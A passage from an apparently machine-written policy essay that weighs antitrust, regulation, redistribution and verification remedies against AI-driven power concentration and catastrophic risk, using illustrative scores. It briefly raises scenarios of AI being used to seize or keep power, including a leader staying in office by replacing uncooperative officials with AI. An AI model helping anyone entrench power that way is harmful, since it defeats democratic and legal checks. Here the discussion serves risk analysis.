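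This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank every remedy by a single score, but many comparisons don't need one. If one version of a law gives officials less power of every kind than another and protects people just as well, it is better no matter how the kinds of power are weighed against each other. For harder cases, it helps to ask how much harm the holder could do alone and whether anyone could reverse it. By that test, a general with sole control of an automated army is more dangerous than the manager of a trillion-dollar fund with small stakes in many companies.

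### Doing nothing also concentrates power

Comparing a remedy with the present can be misleading, because power will shift even if governments do nothing. Suppose a speed limit on AI that improves itself would drive out some small developers and raise the HHI for AI models from 2,100 to 2,600 over five years. If the leading developer would otherwise have used its own AI to pull ahead, raising the index to 3,500, the speed limit would leave the market less concentrated than doing nothing.

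Ownership of AI chips has recently become more concentrated, while competition among model services has increased. 80,000 Hours gives reasons power might stay dispersed without new policies. AI may turn out less capable than many people expect, and those who have power today, including voters, will try to keep it. People who want to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

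*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. They put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 percent both for the centralisation of power and for weapons and cyberattacks, even if people took practical steps to reduce the risks. Their reasons included economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. Expert opinion can't settle how large these dangers are, but it gives little support for ignoring either of them.

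Using inaction as the baseline is a problem because somebody has to predict what would happen. A company that wants an antitrust exemption, or an agency that wants more authority, can make its request look modest by describing a frightening future. Independent forecasters should estimate the baseline, and governments should check those forecasts before renewing any new power.

### The four remedies side by side

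| Remedy | Who gains power, and of what kind | Compared with doing nothing | Who can check it | Can it be undone? | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company coordination | Leading developers gain market power over the pace of AI | Small for shared research, large for a joint slowdown | Courts, unless Congress grants a broad exemption | Easily, while it is voluntary | Could slow the race, but companies can cheat or leave |
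| State regulation | Officials gain information and legal authority | Small for disclosure, very large for a single project | Courts, legislators and voters | By repeal, but perhaps not for a single project | Potentially large, if officials can recognise danger and act in time |
| Redistribution | Legislators and fund managers gain control of income or company votes | Small for minority stakes, very large for half the votes | Voters and courts | Easily for payments, with difficulty for property | Little direct effect, unless a fund uses its votes to slow development |
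| Market design | Officials set the aims, and verifiers or insurers gain influence | Small for voluntary verification, very large for compute permits | Courts and rival verifiers | Usually, by changing the rules | Useful for common failures, weaker for rare disasters unless the state limits computing |

Versions of the same remedy differ from one another at least as much as different remedies do. For example, a disclosure law and a single national project are both forms of state control, but the law has more in common with voluntary verification than with the project.

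### How the weights change the answer

Suppose someone has to choose between giving the state power to block models and setting up voluntary verification. The scores in this table are invented and run from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Remedy | Keeping power dispersed | Reducing catastrophic risk | Total if risk counts for 40% | Total if risk counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State power to block models | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
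| Voluntary verification | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Each total is a weighted average. With a weight of 40 percent on catastrophic risk, for example, the state's power to block scores $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 8 = 5.0$. Verification scores higher at that weight, but the power to block scores higher at 70 percent. If $w$ is the weight on risk, blocking scores $3 + 5w$ and verification scores $8 - 4w$, so blocking moves ahead when $w$ passes 5/9, or about 56 percent.

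People with the same values can rank remedies differently. Suppose two people give catastrophic risk a weight of 70 percent, but one doubts that officials would recognise a dangerous model, so scores blocking at 6 for risk instead of 8. Blocking's total then falls to 5.1, just below verification's 5.2. Better evidence about how well regulators can test models could settle that disagreement without changing anyone's values.

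A weighted average also assumes that enough safety can make up for any loss of dispersed power. Someone who thinks lost power can never be regained might reject this and require every remedy to score at least 4 for dispersal, which would rule out blocking whatever the weights. Someone who fears extinction could likewise set a minimum score for safety.

### Which remedies conflict and which check each other

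Some of the remedies work against each other. Strict antitrust enforcement conflicts with a joint slowdown, safety tests may conflict with the open release of frontier models, and a dividend paid from AI profits conflicts with stronger competition. A government that owned half of every AI company would also have a financial reason to weaken its own safety regulator.

Other remedies can restrain each other. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to slow down if their models crossed a danger threshold, and let them work out the technical details together. The companies would supply knowledge that officials lack, but Congress would set the threshold and the law would expire unless Congress renewed it. Outside evaluators with a legal right of access would check compliance and publish their findings. Customers and smaller competitors could challenge the companies' standards in court. The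 companies could not keep the slowdown going just to protect their profits, and officials would find it harder to single out one company for punishment.

This arrangement would work only if the evaluators were independent. If two evaluators each miss 20 percent of serious breaches, and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. If both rely on the same test results from the developer, they may miss the same 20 percent. The study of 272 experts raises a similar worry about companies and governments. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so companies and governments could become less careful at the same time.

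Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and publicly owned AI infrastructure. Officials and citizens could then examine a company's claims without depending on its models. But public infrastructure would give the government more power, so evaluators and courts would need access to it too.

### What would change people's minds

People disagree about these remedies in large part because they disagree about how near and how large the danger is. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world with a "friendly" one, where technologies that would almost inevitably end civilisation are extremely unlikely, and thinks many disputes about AI depend on which world people believe they live in. Those who think catastrophe is remote should reconsider if a controlled trial showed that untrained people could use a widely available model to complete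 the hardest steps in making a dangerous pathogen. Those who think it is close should reconsider if models with that ability circulated for years while vaccines and other defences kept attacks small. A few years without a disaster would not be enough, because that often happens even when the yearly risk is serious.

People also disagree about whether states or companies are easier to restrain. Supporters of state power should become more cautious if officials used a safety law to punish a company for refusing to help with surveillance, and the courts let them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a partial warning, although a judge temporarily blocked some of the Pentagon's measures. Those who trust companies more should change their minds if a developer broke a published safety commitment, shut out the evaluator who reported it and kept its customers. Neither reputation nor competition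 would have restrained the developer.

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether people can regain power once they have lost it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, but neither agency could have replaced its opponents with machines. Optimists about this should worry if a leader lost an election or a court case and stayed in office because AI systems did the work of officials who refused to cooperate. Pessimists could take some comfort if automated systems refused a leader's unlawful orders in a real crisis, or if a legislature took back a major AI power that the executive wanted to keep.
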